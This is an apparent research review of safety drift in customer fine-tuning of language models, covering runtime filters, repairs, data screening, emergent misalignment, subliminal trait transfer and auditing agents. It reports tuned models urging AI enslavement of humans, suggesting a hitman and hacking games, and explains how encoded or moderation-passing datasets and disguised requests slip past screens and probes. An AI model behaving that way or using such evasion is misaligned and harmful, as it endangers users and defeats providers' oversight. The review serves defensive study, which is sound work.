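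When a request arrives, the system compares the model's internal state with its states on two stored sets of requests, one harmful and one harmless. If the state is closer to those for the harmful set, the add-on switches on. Otherwise, the customer's tuned model answers without it.

On film reviews with up to 20% harmful examples, the average harmful score fell from 11.5% to 0.1%, while accuracy stayed at about 92%. Activating the add-on only for suspicious requests did more to preserve accuracy than the choice of layers did. Accuracy at sorting news stories was 84.3% with this selective activation and 72.7% with the add-on permanently on. Training the add-on on all the other layers instead worked almost as well on a Mistral model and only slightly worse on a Qwen one. The method gave much less protection against requests disguised to get past safeguards, since a disguise can also prevent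 the add-on from activating.

HyperSafe, which appeared in July, goes further by leaving the tuned weights unchanged. It attaches a side network, about 3% to 4% of the model's size, that reads the tuned model's internal state and scores each request from 0 (safe) to 1 (harmful). The system refuses requests that score above a threshold, and the tuned model answers the rest exactly as it would without the side network. In effect, this is a runtime filter that the provider builds for a particular customer's model.

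Training a new filter for every customer would be slow, so Aliev and colleagues trained another network, called a hypernetwork, to produce the filter's weights. It works from a fingerprint of the tuned model, which consists of the average internal state at each layer l over N sample requests from the customer's field:

aₗ = (1/N) Σ hₗ(xᵢ)

where hₗ(xᵢ) is the state at layer l after the model has read request xᵢ. The fingerprint shows how fine-tuning has shifted the model's representations, and the hypernetwork turns it into a finished filter in one step, with no further training.

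The team tuned Qwen2-7B and Llama-3-8B models on 22 datasets, trained the hypernetwork on 18 of them at a time and tested it on the other four. Harmful answers fell from between 19% and 31% to below 1% on each of these new models, and task accuracy stayed within 1% on average. The main test requests came from the same public collection as the harmful requests used to train the filters, although no request appeared in both. Accuracy on quizzes, maths and code doesn't measure whether the filter rejects harmless requests that sound alarming.

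Leaving the weights alone preserves performance on the customer's task, but the underlying model remains as unsafe as before. If a harmful request gets past the filter, or the provider switches the filter off by mistake, the model is no more likely to refuse than it was without the filter. The same is true of SLDR when its add-on stays off.

### What the innocent customer gets

Supporters say repair works best for customers who mean no harm, and most of the papers tested models tuned only on harmless data. The rows below show how much difference each repair made, but the repairs can't be ranked against each other because the teams used different models, requests and judges.

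| Repair | Harmless training data | Harmful requests that succeeded, before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety vector | Instructions, code and maths | 33.6% | 12.2% |
| Safe LoRA | Alpaca | 86.7% | 6.7% |
| Antidote | Film reviews | 52.3% | 52.9% |
| One refusal | Dialogue summaries (Llama-3.1) | 30.9% | 0.0% |
| SLDR | Film reviews | 1.6% | 0.1% |
| HyperSafe | Datasets new to the hypernetwork | 19–31% | Below 1% |

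Every method except Antidote removed most of the drift. Antidote did not help a model trained on no harmful examples. For a company with a harmless dataset and a model that has failed its safety test, even the 12.2% in the first row is a better starting point than an error message with instructions to review its data.

Fine-tuning can also make a model refuse too much, and then these repairs may not help. Han and Takahashi found that four models tuned from Qwen3-1.7B had not become less safe on average, but their score for over-refusal had worsened by 20 points. The patch raised their safety above the reference model's but recovered only about 36% of the overall loss. A customer with such a model needs fewer refusals, and most of these methods are designed to add them. Safe LoRA might do better because it cuts back the customer's update instead of pushing the model towards refusal, but Hsu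 and colleagues tested it only on models that refused too little.

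## Whether screening can see what training will do

Data screening works only if the provider can find the harm in a file before training on it. Supporters of constraints and repairs doubt that providers can do this, especially when a customer means no harm and the model becomes less safe even though nothing in the data looks wrong.

### The same data, different damage

The clearest measurements of this drift come from Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026), who built SafeTune, a software library for comparing constraints and repairs under the same tests, in *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*. To get models that needed repair, they fine-tuned four small open models on harmless data in up to five subjects, giving 16 pairs of model and subject. Each run used LoRA with the same settings and made one pass through the data. They then averaged each model's refusal rate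 over seven sets of harmful requests, about 4,000 in all.

| Model | Refusal rate before | Maths | Code | General instructions | Medicine | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.3% | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.1% | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 70.1% | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | – | – |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.5% | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | – | – |

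The last five columns give the change in percentage points. Refusal fell in 15 of the 16 pairs, and only Gemma's training on maths left it unchanged.

The subject of the training data gives a provider some idea of how much safety will fall. The fall was never more than 5.6 points for maths and never less than 26.4 for general instructions. But the subject is almost useless as a predictor for code, where the average fall was 29.2 points. The larger Llama model lost about that much, while the smaller one lost 35 points more and Qwen lost 29 points less. Knowing the model isn't enough to predict the fall either, since the smaller Llama lost more than the larger one on code and law but less on medicine.

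A better classifier could not fix this, because a content screen calculates its score from the file alone and so must give the same forecast for every model. If one model loses 0.3 points and another loses 64.5 after training on the same code data, the best single forecast is 32.4, which is wrong by 32.1 points for both. Screens that use gradients or internal states, such as GradShield and DataShield, avoid this problem because they can calculate a new score for each model. The probable cause of the variation is another reason to prefer them: an example's gradient depends on the model's current weights as well as on the text, so the same lines of code can push one model away from refusing and barely affect another.

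Seth and colleagues ran each pair only once, so the small differences in the table may be due to chance, though a gap of 64 points is unlikely to be. Longer training or other LoRA settings might change the pattern. They advise measuring drift in each model before deployment rather than inferring it from the subject.

One of their case studies shows another limit of general-purpose screens. They fine-tuned a model on 1,035 loan decisions to assess credit risk. Its refusal rate on ordinary harmful requests fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%, but in tests on fair lending, the share of answers that cited a protected characteristic such as sex or religion rose from 66.7% to 95.8%. A filter for violence and hate is not designed to flag loan decisions. To anticipate this result, a provider would have to know what the customer wanted the model for and what fair lending requires.

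### Narrow flaws, broad misbehaviour

Some datasets contain real faults that lead to much wider problems than they suggest. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw and no warning about it. On new coding tasks, the tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, such as claiming that AIs should enslave humans and suggesting a hitman to a user who was tired of her husband. On eight selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original model. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment.

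Betley and colleagues compared this model with three kinds of control. Models trained on secure code did not develop the same behaviour. Models trained to stop refusing complied with harmful requests but did not misbehave so broadly. In the most informative control, the training data contained the same flawed code but the user asked for it to be insecure, for instance to teach a class, and this did not produce the effect either. They infer that the model learns from the apparent intent behind the assistant's answers as well as from their content.

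This makes screening harder, because the dangerous dataset and the harmless one contain identical answers. A screen that checked only the answers for security flaws would reject the teacher's harmless dataset along with the dangerous one. Screening has to consider each answer together with its request to judge whether the answer betrays the user's trust.

A specialist can at least find the flaws in code, but advice can be harder to check. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports broad misalignment after training on incorrect answers in any of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. It also found that subtly wrong answers did slightly more damage than obviously wrong ones. To catch the subtly wrong answers, a provider would need expertise in every field its customers work in.

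It is less clear how much of the data must be flawed. Betley and colleagues cite evidence that the effect requires at least 75% of the examples to contain insecure code. Any screen that could recognise the flaws would refuse such a file. But *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that smaller shares can also do damage that is easy to miss. After training on flawed code mixed with good data, DeepSeek-V3.1 seemed aligned on standard questions whatever the share of flawed code, but when its standing instruction concerned coding, it misbehaved more as that share rose.

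Later work confirms that emergent misalignment is real but suggests that the original figures overstate how common it is. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o, then trained 12 open models on secure and insecure code with two random seeds each. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, the leading models of the two largest families, showed it with both seeds, and three others showed it with one. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that the original team chose its eight questions because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6% rather than 20%.

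Large models seem especially susceptible to insecure code. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found lower alignment after such training in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two Qwen models with at least 235 billion weights. But Betley and colleagues cite studies that found the effect in smaller chat models, with 0.5 to 32 billion weights, after other kinds of narrow training.

The most important result for screening is that the same file can be safe or unsafe depending on how long training lasts. By step 8 of 40, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of the insecure-coding task but was not significantly more misaligned than a model trained on secure code; the misalignment came later. In five of Schreiber and Goldstein's seven affected runs, stopping early could have avoided the misalignment while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned. Betley and colleagues are more doubtful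 about early stopping, because their Qwen model kept improving at the task after misalignment began to appear.

Whoever is right about that remedy, the length of training is a setting that can't be read from the dataset file. Chance also matters. With the same data and settings, the 70-billion-weight Llama model became significantly misaligned with one random seed but not with the other, so inspecting the dataset could not have distinguished the two runs.

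The starting model may offer better clues. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal state on a test question, recorded before any narrow training, could help predict how aligned its answer would be afterwards. Providers have access to this information, which customers usually lack. But it is still a forecast about a particular model, and a content screen examines only the data.

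### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A sufficiently expert reader could find the faults in insecure code or bad medical advice, but the data in subliminal learning may contain nothing for a reader to find. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) told one copy of GPT-4.1 nano, the teacher, that it loved owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They discarded answers in the wrong format, kept 10,000 and fine-tuned a second copy, the student, on them through OpenAI's service. The student chose owls more than 60% of the time when asked for its favourite animal, up from 12% before training. Numbers from a teacher without the instruction, or from teachers told to love other animals, did not have this effect.

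More worryingly, misalignment passed from teacher to student in the same way. The team made a misaligned teacher by training GPT-4.1 on insecure code, then removed 34 numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, from the teacher's output. Students trained on the remaining numbers gave misaligned answers almost 10% of the time. The rate was zero for the original model and below 1% for students whose teachers had been trained on secure code or on insecure code that the user had requested.

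An experiment with school maths is closer to what a customer might do. The misaligned teacher model wrote out its reasoning for each problem, and the team deleted every solution with a wrong answer or any sign of misalignment. The student model trained on the remaining solutions still gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions about 8% of the time, compared with less than 1% for the controls.

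A company could do something similar without meaning any harm. Suppose the tutoring company's chatbot has drifted. The company has it write thousands of maths solutions, discards the incorrect ones and fine-tunes a fresh copy of the original model on the rest. Every training example would be a correct solution to a maths problem.

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain the effect, and a simplified version of the argument is short. The teacher and student start from the same weights, and t is the small change that gave the teacher its trait. For some unrelated input, J lists how much the model's output changes when each weight increases slightly. The teacher's output therefore differs from the student's by about J · t. Training the student to match that output moves its weights in proportion to

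(J · t) J

Multiplying the movement by t shows whether it brings the student closer to the teacher's trait. The result is (J · t)², which cannot be negative.

For a model with two weights, let t be (1, 2) and J be (3, −1). Then J · t is 3 − 2 = 1, and the student moves in the direction (3, −1). The second weight moves away from the teacher's, but the dot product of the student's direction with t is positive, so the student still moves towards the teacher overall. The calculation makes no use of what the input is about. It requires the student and teacher to share a starting point, and it covers only one small step, so it doesn't predict how strong the effect will be after thousands of steps.

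The experiments also suggest that a shared starting point matters. Traits passed between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly began from the same weights, but not reliably between other pairs of different models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer in either direction between a Qwen model and an OLMo model. If so, the main risk on a hosted service would come from data written by the provider's own models or closely related ones.

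Other researchers have reproduced the effect but disagree about how robust it is. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) confirmed the effect in Qwen and Gemma but found almost no effect in Ministral. They also trained a simple classifier to distinguish numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for pandas from ordinary ones. It scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

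Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect is fragile. In their open models, it was strongest with LoRA add-ons of intermediate size and disappeared when training changed all the weights. It also depended on the standing instruction. At one LoRA size, a Qwen student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the instruction used in training and 12.9% with no instruction, compared with 8.9% before training. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) disputes the link to LoRA, because a stronger variant of the method passed on a trait even when training changed all the weights.

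Even if Nief and colleagues are right, their result is little reassurance to a provider. They found the effect when models were trained with LoRA and the same standing instruction was used in training and afterwards. Microsoft uses LoRA for its hosted service, and a customer may well put the same instruction in the training data and the finished product.

Behaviour more serious than a fondness for wolves can also pass through. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), students trained only on numbers tried to hack a game in 58.3% of episodes, compared with at most 7.3% for control students. Ordinary prose can also transmit traits. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) trained a student on faithful paraphrases written by a teacher with a favourite animal. The student's preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 points when the text was unrelated to the trait and by 18.1 points when the text contradicted it.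 The paper concludes that filtering for content appears insufficient, and suggests tracking where data came from and testing the model that wrote it.

### Finding a hidden trait

Reading the data may fail where other ways of analysing it succeed. Fine-tuning holds the standing instruction fixed and changes the weights to make the answers more likely. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, do the reverse. Their method, SALVE, holds the weights fixed and searches for the instruction s that minimises

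Σ −log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, s; θ)

where xᵢ and yᵢ are the request and answer in example i. If a teacher wrote the numbers under an instruction to love cats, that instruction should explain them better than any other.

On number data from four animal-loving teachers, the average penalty per token was 0.523 with no instruction and 0.410 with the true instruction. SALVE's instructions reached 0.437 and named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs, compared with seven for the best older method. SALVE also worked on files that mixed the teacher's data with unrelated data, naming the trait whenever the mixture still changed the student's behaviour. Because SALVE needs only the dataset and the reference model, a provider could run it before training.

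Using SALVE to refuse jobs would be harder. It sometimes found a trait in data that did not pass it on to the trained model, so a correct finding could still lead to a needless refusal. Every honest dataset also has some instruction that fits it best, such as "You are a patient maths teacher", which might be the one for the tutoring company. Someone would have to decide which instructions are a cause for concern.

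A second method has to wait until training is over. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, fine-tune the same model separately on several datasets from one teacher and compare the weight changes. A hidden trait should appear to about the same extent in every run, whereas useful skills vary with the task. Their method, STIFLE, estimates the trait's direction as

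S⁻¹ Δ̄

where Δ̄ is the average weight change and S measures how much the changes vary between runs. Suppose three runs move the weights by 1.1, 0.8 and 1.1 along the trait's direction, and by 1, 5 and 9 along a skill's direction. The skill has the larger average, 5 against 1. But its variance is about 10.7, compared with 0.02 for the trait. Dividing each average by its variance gives about 0.5 for the skill and 50 for the trait, which now stands out.

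The provider can then amplify that direction in the model to learn what the trait is, or remove the direction. The method requires several varied datasets from the same teacher, which a single fine-tuning job rarely supplies. It might suit a provider that suspects one of its own models is passing on a trait.

### When every example passes

Malicious customers can exploit the same weakness. People have removed a model's safeguards on commercial services using datasets in which every example passed moderation, according to *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025).

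A screen that counts flagged examples will accept a file with no flags, even if the examples together teach something harmful. A more accurate classifier helps only if individual examples show some sign of harm, and lowering the threshold for a flag mostly means refusing more honest customers. To find harm that exists only in the whole set, a provider needs to examine the examples together, as the auditing agents of Egler and colleagues do, or examine the model after training.

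*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* introduces CIFR, a benchmark for defences against customers who train a model to exchange harmful content in encoded form. CIFR includes both harmful and harmless fine-tuning jobs. It reserves some kinds of encoding for the final test, so a defence can't succeed just by memorising the encodings used to develop it.

The proposed defence is a probe, a very simple classifier that uses a model's internal state instead of its text. It multiplies each number that one layer produces at the end of a request by a learned weight, adds the results and turns the total into a probability that the request is harmful. The researchers trained a single probe on the internal states of many tuned versions of Llama-3.1-70B and compared it with OpenAI's moderation tool, a separate Claude model and the tuned model's own judgement. The table gives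 each method's lowest and highest accuracy across the benchmark's datasets.

| Monitor | Encoded harmful content | Harmless fine-tuning jobs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 0–0.2% | 65.9–99.8% |
| Separate Claude model | 45.8–100% | 83.0–99.7% |
| Tuned model judging itself | 87.4–99.9% | 86.0–99.9% |
| Probe | 96.8–100% | 99.6–100% |

The probe averaged over 99% on encoded content and did well on kinds of encoding it wasn't trained on. This suggests that a tuned model still represents harmful content as harmful even when an outside reader can't recognise it. The researchers could also detect harm perfectly along each of the first hundred independent directions they extracted. They therefore caution that a probe that follows one direction might miss harm represented in another.

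The result does not show that data screening works, because the probe is a runtime filter and acts only after the provider has trained on the data. The probe also needed some encoded examples in its own training, since it generalised poorly to encoded content when the researchers trained it on plain text alone.

The 99% doesn't apply to every kind of attack either. The researchers did not test the probe against adaptive attackers. They also say that CIFR doesn't cover all harmful behaviour or all encodings. Its harmful tests use harmful requests, so it gives no evidence about a model with emergent misalignment, which may give a malicious answer to someone who only says they are bored.

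### What screening still catches

Screening works best on openly harmful text, especially when there is a lot of it. If 100 of a file's 1,000 examples are harmful, the moderation model that Huang and colleagues tested would flag about 92 of them and 33 of the other 900. The total of 125 is about twice the limit of 60 flags in the earlier example, so the provider would almost always refuse the file if the model's errors are roughly independent.

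A file of ten openly harmful examples and nothing else is even easier to catch, because the chance that the same model would miss all ten is practically zero. That reliability depends on a good classifier and a strict limit, and a provider can't take it for granted, since OpenAI's screen let through a file of that kind in 2023. But current tools are well able to do this kind of screening, which covers the crudest attacks and the worst cases of accidental contamination.

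The share of examples a screen flags may also be a warning sign, even when deleting those examples does not make the file safe. In the maths experiment by Cloud and colleagues, the filter for wrong answers and signs of misalignment removed 56% of the misaligned teacher's solutions, compared with 12% and 23% for the two aligned teachers. Training on the remaining solutions still passed on the misalignment. A provider that looked at the share of flagged examples would have had good reason to refuse the file instead of cleaning it.

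## Whether tests of the finished model find the harm

When a customer's file looks clean, the provider can still test the fine-tuned model before deploying it, but the test checks only how the model responds to the requests it includes. The most detailed evidence on how much this limit matters for hosted fine-tuning comes from the auditing-agent study that Egler and colleagues published in October 2025.

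### Thirteen models, 20 audits each

The team used OpenAI's public service to make 13 fine-tuned models from GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. To make eight of them harmful, the team reproduced attacks from earlier research, then confirmed that each model gave harmful answers to someone who knew how to ask. The other five were tuned on harmless data: Alpaca, HelpSteer (another public collection of instructions), questions about proteins and disease, text in Kashmiri, and a control dataset from Betley and colleagues in which the user asks for insecure code.

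The auditor, built on Claude Sonnet 4, examined each model 20 times with each set of tools, giving 160 audits of harmful models and 100 of harmless ones per set. It scored risk on a ten-point scale, and the team set cut-offs that allowed false alarms in 0%, 1% or 5% of the audits of harmless models. The table shows the share of audits of harmful models that the auditor flagged at each cut-off.

| Auditor's tools | 0% false positives | 1% | 5% |
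|---|---|---|---|
| Standard benchmark only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Questions to both models only | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Training data only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Data and questions | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Data, questions, standard benchmark | 1.9% | 35.6% | 58.8% |
| Data, questions, tailored benchmark | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| Data, questions, summary of the data | 41.9% | 43.7% | 51.1% |
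| Data, questions, tailored benchmark, summary | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| Full set (the row above, plus running code) | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The standard benchmark consists of the 330 harmful requests that Qi and colleagues used in 2023. In the tailored version, the auditor can rewrite them to match patterns it found in the customer's data.

At a 1% false positive rate, the standard benchmark alone detected harm in 19.4% of audits of harmful models, only reading the data detected it in 23.1%, and the full set of tools detected it in 56.2%. Because the team chose attacks that existing checks miss, the 19.4% is a poor guide to how often a benchmark would catch a model trained on carelessly collected data. With the full set, the auditor detected every kind of attack at least some of the time, but it had the most trouble with subliminal learning.

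### One false alarm in a hundred

The 56.2% detection rate depends heavily on a single audit. With 100 harmless audits, a 1% false positive rate means one false alarm. At a cut-off of 9, the full set of tools produced that false alarm and flagged 90 of the 160 harmful audits (56.2%). Raising the cut-off to 10 removed the false alarm but reduced detection to 10 of 160 (6.2%), so the auditor must have given the other 80 a score of exactly 9, the same score it gave the harmless model. If it had scored that one harmless audit 8, the full set would have detected 56.2% with no false alarms.

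A smaller set of tools, with the data, questions and the tailored benchmark, detected 45.3% without a false alarm. A provider would therefore pick the full set if it used the 1% column, but the smaller set if it used the 0% column. The results in the last two rows of the table also depend heavily on the column used. At 1%, the ability to run code appears to raise detection from 4.2% to 56.2%, but at 5% the two sets detect almost the same share. Most of the gain at 1% probably comes from how the auditor happened to score one or two harmless audits.

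One false alarm in 100 independent audits is compatible with a true false alarm rate from almost zero to about 5.4%, at 95% confidence. That range is too narrow because the 100 audits covered only five models. Auditing the same model 20 times shows how consistent the auditor is, but it is weak evidence about whether the auditor would wrongly flag the next honest customer's model. If a check correctly passed all five harmless jobs, its actual false alarm rate could still be as high as 45%.

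A steadier measure uses every possible cut-off and gives the chance that a randomly chosen audit of a harmful model scores higher than one of a harmless model. Guessing would score 0.5. The standard benchmark scored 0.76. The auditor scored 0.85 with the data alone, 0.87 with the smaller set of tools and 0.81 with the full set, which was worse than with the data alone.

Pooling ten audits that used the data and questions also made the choice of cut-off matter much less. Detection rose only from 49.4% with no false positives to 55.8% at a 5% false-positive rate. One such audit cost about $1, while the average fine-tuning job cost $120. Ten audits and a final review would add only about a tenth to the price.

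### What counts as a harmless model

Egler and colleagues labelled the models by how they had made them, which is not always a good guide to how a model behaves. The auditor gave high scores to the Kashmiri model, which sometimes answered harmful requests, though not very coherently or helpfully. That is real safety drift, and a provider would want to know about it. The auditor also gave the protein model high scores because it took the training data for false medical information, which looks like a plain mistake. Counting both results as false positives makes the auditor look less accurate than it is.

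The right label for the insecure code can depend on the model. *Conditional misalignment* reports that GPT-4.1, after training on the same file, gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the questions resembled the training prompts, which mentioned teaching a class. GPT-4o, which Egler and colleagues used for this file, stayed below 0.5% in similar tests. The "harmless" label was therefore fair in their study but would have been doubtful for GPT-4.1.

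More thorough testing makes the labelling problem worse. Egler and colleagues acknowledge that a strong enough auditor can get harmful answers out of a harmless model. A provider can partly correct for this by asking the reference model the same questions.

### Behaviour that appears only under some conditions

Some models misbehave only when a request has a particular feature, such as a subject, a format or a certain phrase. If a share f of the requests from which a provider draws its test have that feature, the chance that a test of n requests contains none of them is

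(1 − f)ⁿ

If one request in 1,000 has the feature that triggers the harmful behaviour, a test of 330 requests has a 72% chance of containing none and so missing the problem. Tripling the test lowers that chance to 37%. But if the feature never occurs in the provider's collection of harmful requests, no number of requests drawn from it will reveal the behaviour.

This can happen without an attacker. In one experiment in *Conditional misalignment*, GPT-4o was fine-tuned on recipes, a fifth of which were unsafe fish recipes. It gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions and did as well as the original model on a test of truthfulness. But when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, rather than a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. After training on a mixture of good data and insecure code, GPT-4o behaved much as DeepSeek-V3.1 had. When 20% of the mixture was insecure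 code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time in the standard test, but 22.3% of the time with a standing instruction to format answers like code.

A customer's real requests usually resemble its training data. A software company whose training data includes some insecure code would therefore send its model the kind of requests that trigger the misbehaviour, but the provider's general test would not include them.

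Access to the training data helps testers decide what to ask. In the auditing study, an auditor that could put any question to the tuned model and the reference model, but couldn't see the data, detected only 1.4% of harmful audits at a 1% false positive rate. An auditor with the data could form a theory about what the tuned model had learned, write requests to test that theory, and see whether the two models answered differently.

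The comparison between the standard and tailored benchmarks supports this, but only at low false positive rates. For an auditor that already had the data and could question both models, tailoring raised detection from 1.9% to 45.3% with no false positives, and from 35.6% to 47.7% at a 1% false positive rate. At a 5% rate it made no difference. Tailored tests may mainly have confirmed suspicions the auditor would have had anyway. That would still be valuable to a provider, which needs good grounds for refusing a paying customer.

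A provider could do a simple version of this without an AI auditor by rerunning its test with the usual harmful requests put into the customer's own format, along with the customer's standing instruction. For the tutoring chatbot, it would ask about shoplifting the way a student would ask the tutor. Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft describes doing this in the documents discussed earlier.

Tailoring tests depends on clues in the data, so it offers little help with subliminal learning. It also depends on a capable auditor. Given the data and questions, OpenAI's o3 detected the harm in 16.6% of audits of harmful models at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 20.3% for Claude Sonnet 4. A Qwen model rarely drew out the harmful behaviour. The team tried to distract its own auditor and failed, but expects that a sophisticated adaptive attacker might succeed.

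### When two benchmarks disagree

Even for behaviour that appears under ordinary conditions, the result can depend on which test the provider uses. Llama-3.1-8B after training on medical data, one of the models that Seth and colleagues measured for drift, refused 79.5% of requests in the HarmBench set and 22.1% in the AdvBench set. A gate that required a refusal rate of 50% would pass this model on HarmBench and block it on AdvBench. The model's average over all seven sets in the study was 56.5%, which does not show how much its refusal rate varied between sets.

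HarmBench and AdvBench differ in how answers are graded as well as in the requests they contain. A language model grades the answers to HarmBench, while a simple program checks whether the answers to AdvBench start with standard refusal phrases. If the medical model responded to a dangerous request with general advice to see a doctor, the language model might well grade the answer as safe, while the program would count it as a failure to refuse. Some of the 57-point gap may therefore come from the grading, though it is unclear how much.

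HarmBench was the stricter test in a separate case, in which the same team fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on 8,000 conversations between patients and doctors. The tuned model refused 57.5% of requests on HarmBench and 81.5% on AdvBench, while the reference model had refused 87.0% and 96.0%. The refusal rate therefore fell by 29.5 points on HarmBench and 14.5 points on AdvBench. Comparing a tuned model with its reference model removes some of the differences between tests, but a provider that allowed a drop of up to 20 points would still fail this model on HarmBench and pass it on AdvBench.

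A provider could run several tests and block the model if it fails any of them. This is safer than averaging the scores, but it lets the crudest test block a model on its own, and some safe models will fail because they decline requests politely in unusual words. The provider could catch many of these cases by reading a sample of the failed answers before rejecting the model.

### The loan model

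The credit-risk model that Seth and colleagues trained shows how a general test can miss the harm that matters most for a particular use. Besides the two measures reported earlier, they counted how often the model refused requests that pushed it towards unlawful lending and scored the quality of its decisions, and they also tried to repair the model.

| Stage | Refused harmful requests | Refused unlawful lending requests | Cited a protected characteristic | Decision quality |
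|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 91.5% | 8.3% | 66.7% | 0.341 |
| After fine-tuning | 87.5% | 0% | 95.8% | 0.524 |
| After weight repair | 93.5% | 4.2% | 91.7% | 0.616 |
| After repair and steering | 97.5% | 8.3% | 83.3% | 0.622 |

Few safety checks would fail the model for the four-point fall in general refusals, yet it no longer refused any unlawful lending requests. The customer also had good reason to be pleased with the model, because its decisions had improved.

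The fall in refusals to zero is small, since the reference model had refused only 8.3% of those requests. All the percentages in the two lending columns are multiples of one twenty-fourth, so the test probably had 24 requests. If so, refusals fell from two to none, which could easily be chance, while answers that cited a protected characteristic rose from 16 to 23, which is much less likely to be. The case is therefore good evidence that fine-tuning made the model's lending advice more discriminatory, but weak evidence that it removed a safeguard.

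The repair is more worrying for a provider. It raised the general refusal rate to 93.5%, above the reference model's, and improved the decisions again. A provider that relied on the general test would conclude that the repair had fully worked. But on the lending test, the repaired model refused perhaps one request, up from none, and still cited a protected characteristic in 91.7% of its answers.

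Seth and colleagues then added steering, which adjusts the model's internal state while it writes an answer. Strong steering in the later layers made the model much less useful. Gentler steering in the early layers brought refusals of unlawful lending requests back to 8.3%, but the model still cited protected characteristics more often than before fine-tuning. They also used a runtime filter but didn't report its effect separately.

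This also happens outside lending. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) describes models that were trained only on examples of behaviour that was good in its original setting, and then applied that behaviour where it was wrong. On questions about gender equality, the share of misaligned answers rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1%. On privacy, it rose from at most 2.4% to 11.9–31.2%. On physical safety, it rose by only 6.3 points at most in the Llama models, but these models had done badly on that subject from the start.

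To catch such problems, a gate needs tests for the customer's field as well as general ones. The customer may be better placed than the provider to write the field-specific tests, but a customer that wants to launch its product has less reason to look for failures.

### Comparing the model before and after

Instead of guessing which requests will reveal a problem, a provider can look for what changed inside the model. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) does this by running the reference model and the tuned model on 10,000 pieces of unrelated web text. At each of the first five tokens, it calculates

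d = (average state of the tuned model) − (average state of the reference model)

and translates d into the words that it makes more likely. For a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, the words included "stocks", "options" and "investments", although the web text had nothing to do with finance. An AI agent that received these results was more than twice as good at identifying the broad purpose of the training as agents that could only chat with the models.

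A provider already has the training data, so it gains little from learning that a customer's model is about finance. The method is more useful when reading the data wouldn't reveal what the model learned. One test model had acquired a love of cats from sequences of numbers, and d pointed to "cat" and "kitty". However, the trace mostly disappeared when the researchers mixed unrelated text into the training data. Customers' datasets are often more varied than the narrow ones tested here, so the trace may be much weaker in practice.

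Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare the models' outputs instead. For each possible next token v, they calculate

Δ(v) = score in the tuned model − score in the reference model

and count how often each token is among those with the largest increases. If "cake" keeps appearing on the list after sentences about football or tax, the customer probably trained the model on baking. This found more relevant words than the activation method did, even with two parts of unrelated text to one part of training data. On models with planted biases, one pass found words related to about a third of the biases, which would give an auditor a useful start but leaves most of them undiscovered.

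*Localize-and-Detect* (2026) uses similar information to find out which task someone has tampered with. It needs only the probabilities of the five most likely tokens at each position. Like a fixed test, it can't find a problem in a task that is missing from the auditor's list of possible tasks, although a provider could use the customer's data to draw up that list.

Better information about a model doesn't always lead to a better audit. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it would not readily admit to. An AI agent that could only chat with a model identified the behaviour 35.5% of the time. The best tool, in which a second AI wrote varied openings for the model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that read or altered the model's internal state helped with some models but did less well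 overall, and one lowered the success rate to 22.3%. Some tools found the right evidence, but the agent ignored it, missed it among irrelevant results or drew the wrong conclusion.

A provider could also try to make the tuned model report its own training. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) used hundreds of models with known behaviours to train a LoRA add-on that makes a new model describe what it has learned. An agent with this tool succeeded 59% of the time on AuditBench, barely above the 58.0% in the original study. The add-on also identified the harmful behaviour in 57.8% of attempts on nine models that covert attacks had corrupted. Building it takes substantial resources, but using it on many models derived from the same one takes few, which would suit a hosted service.

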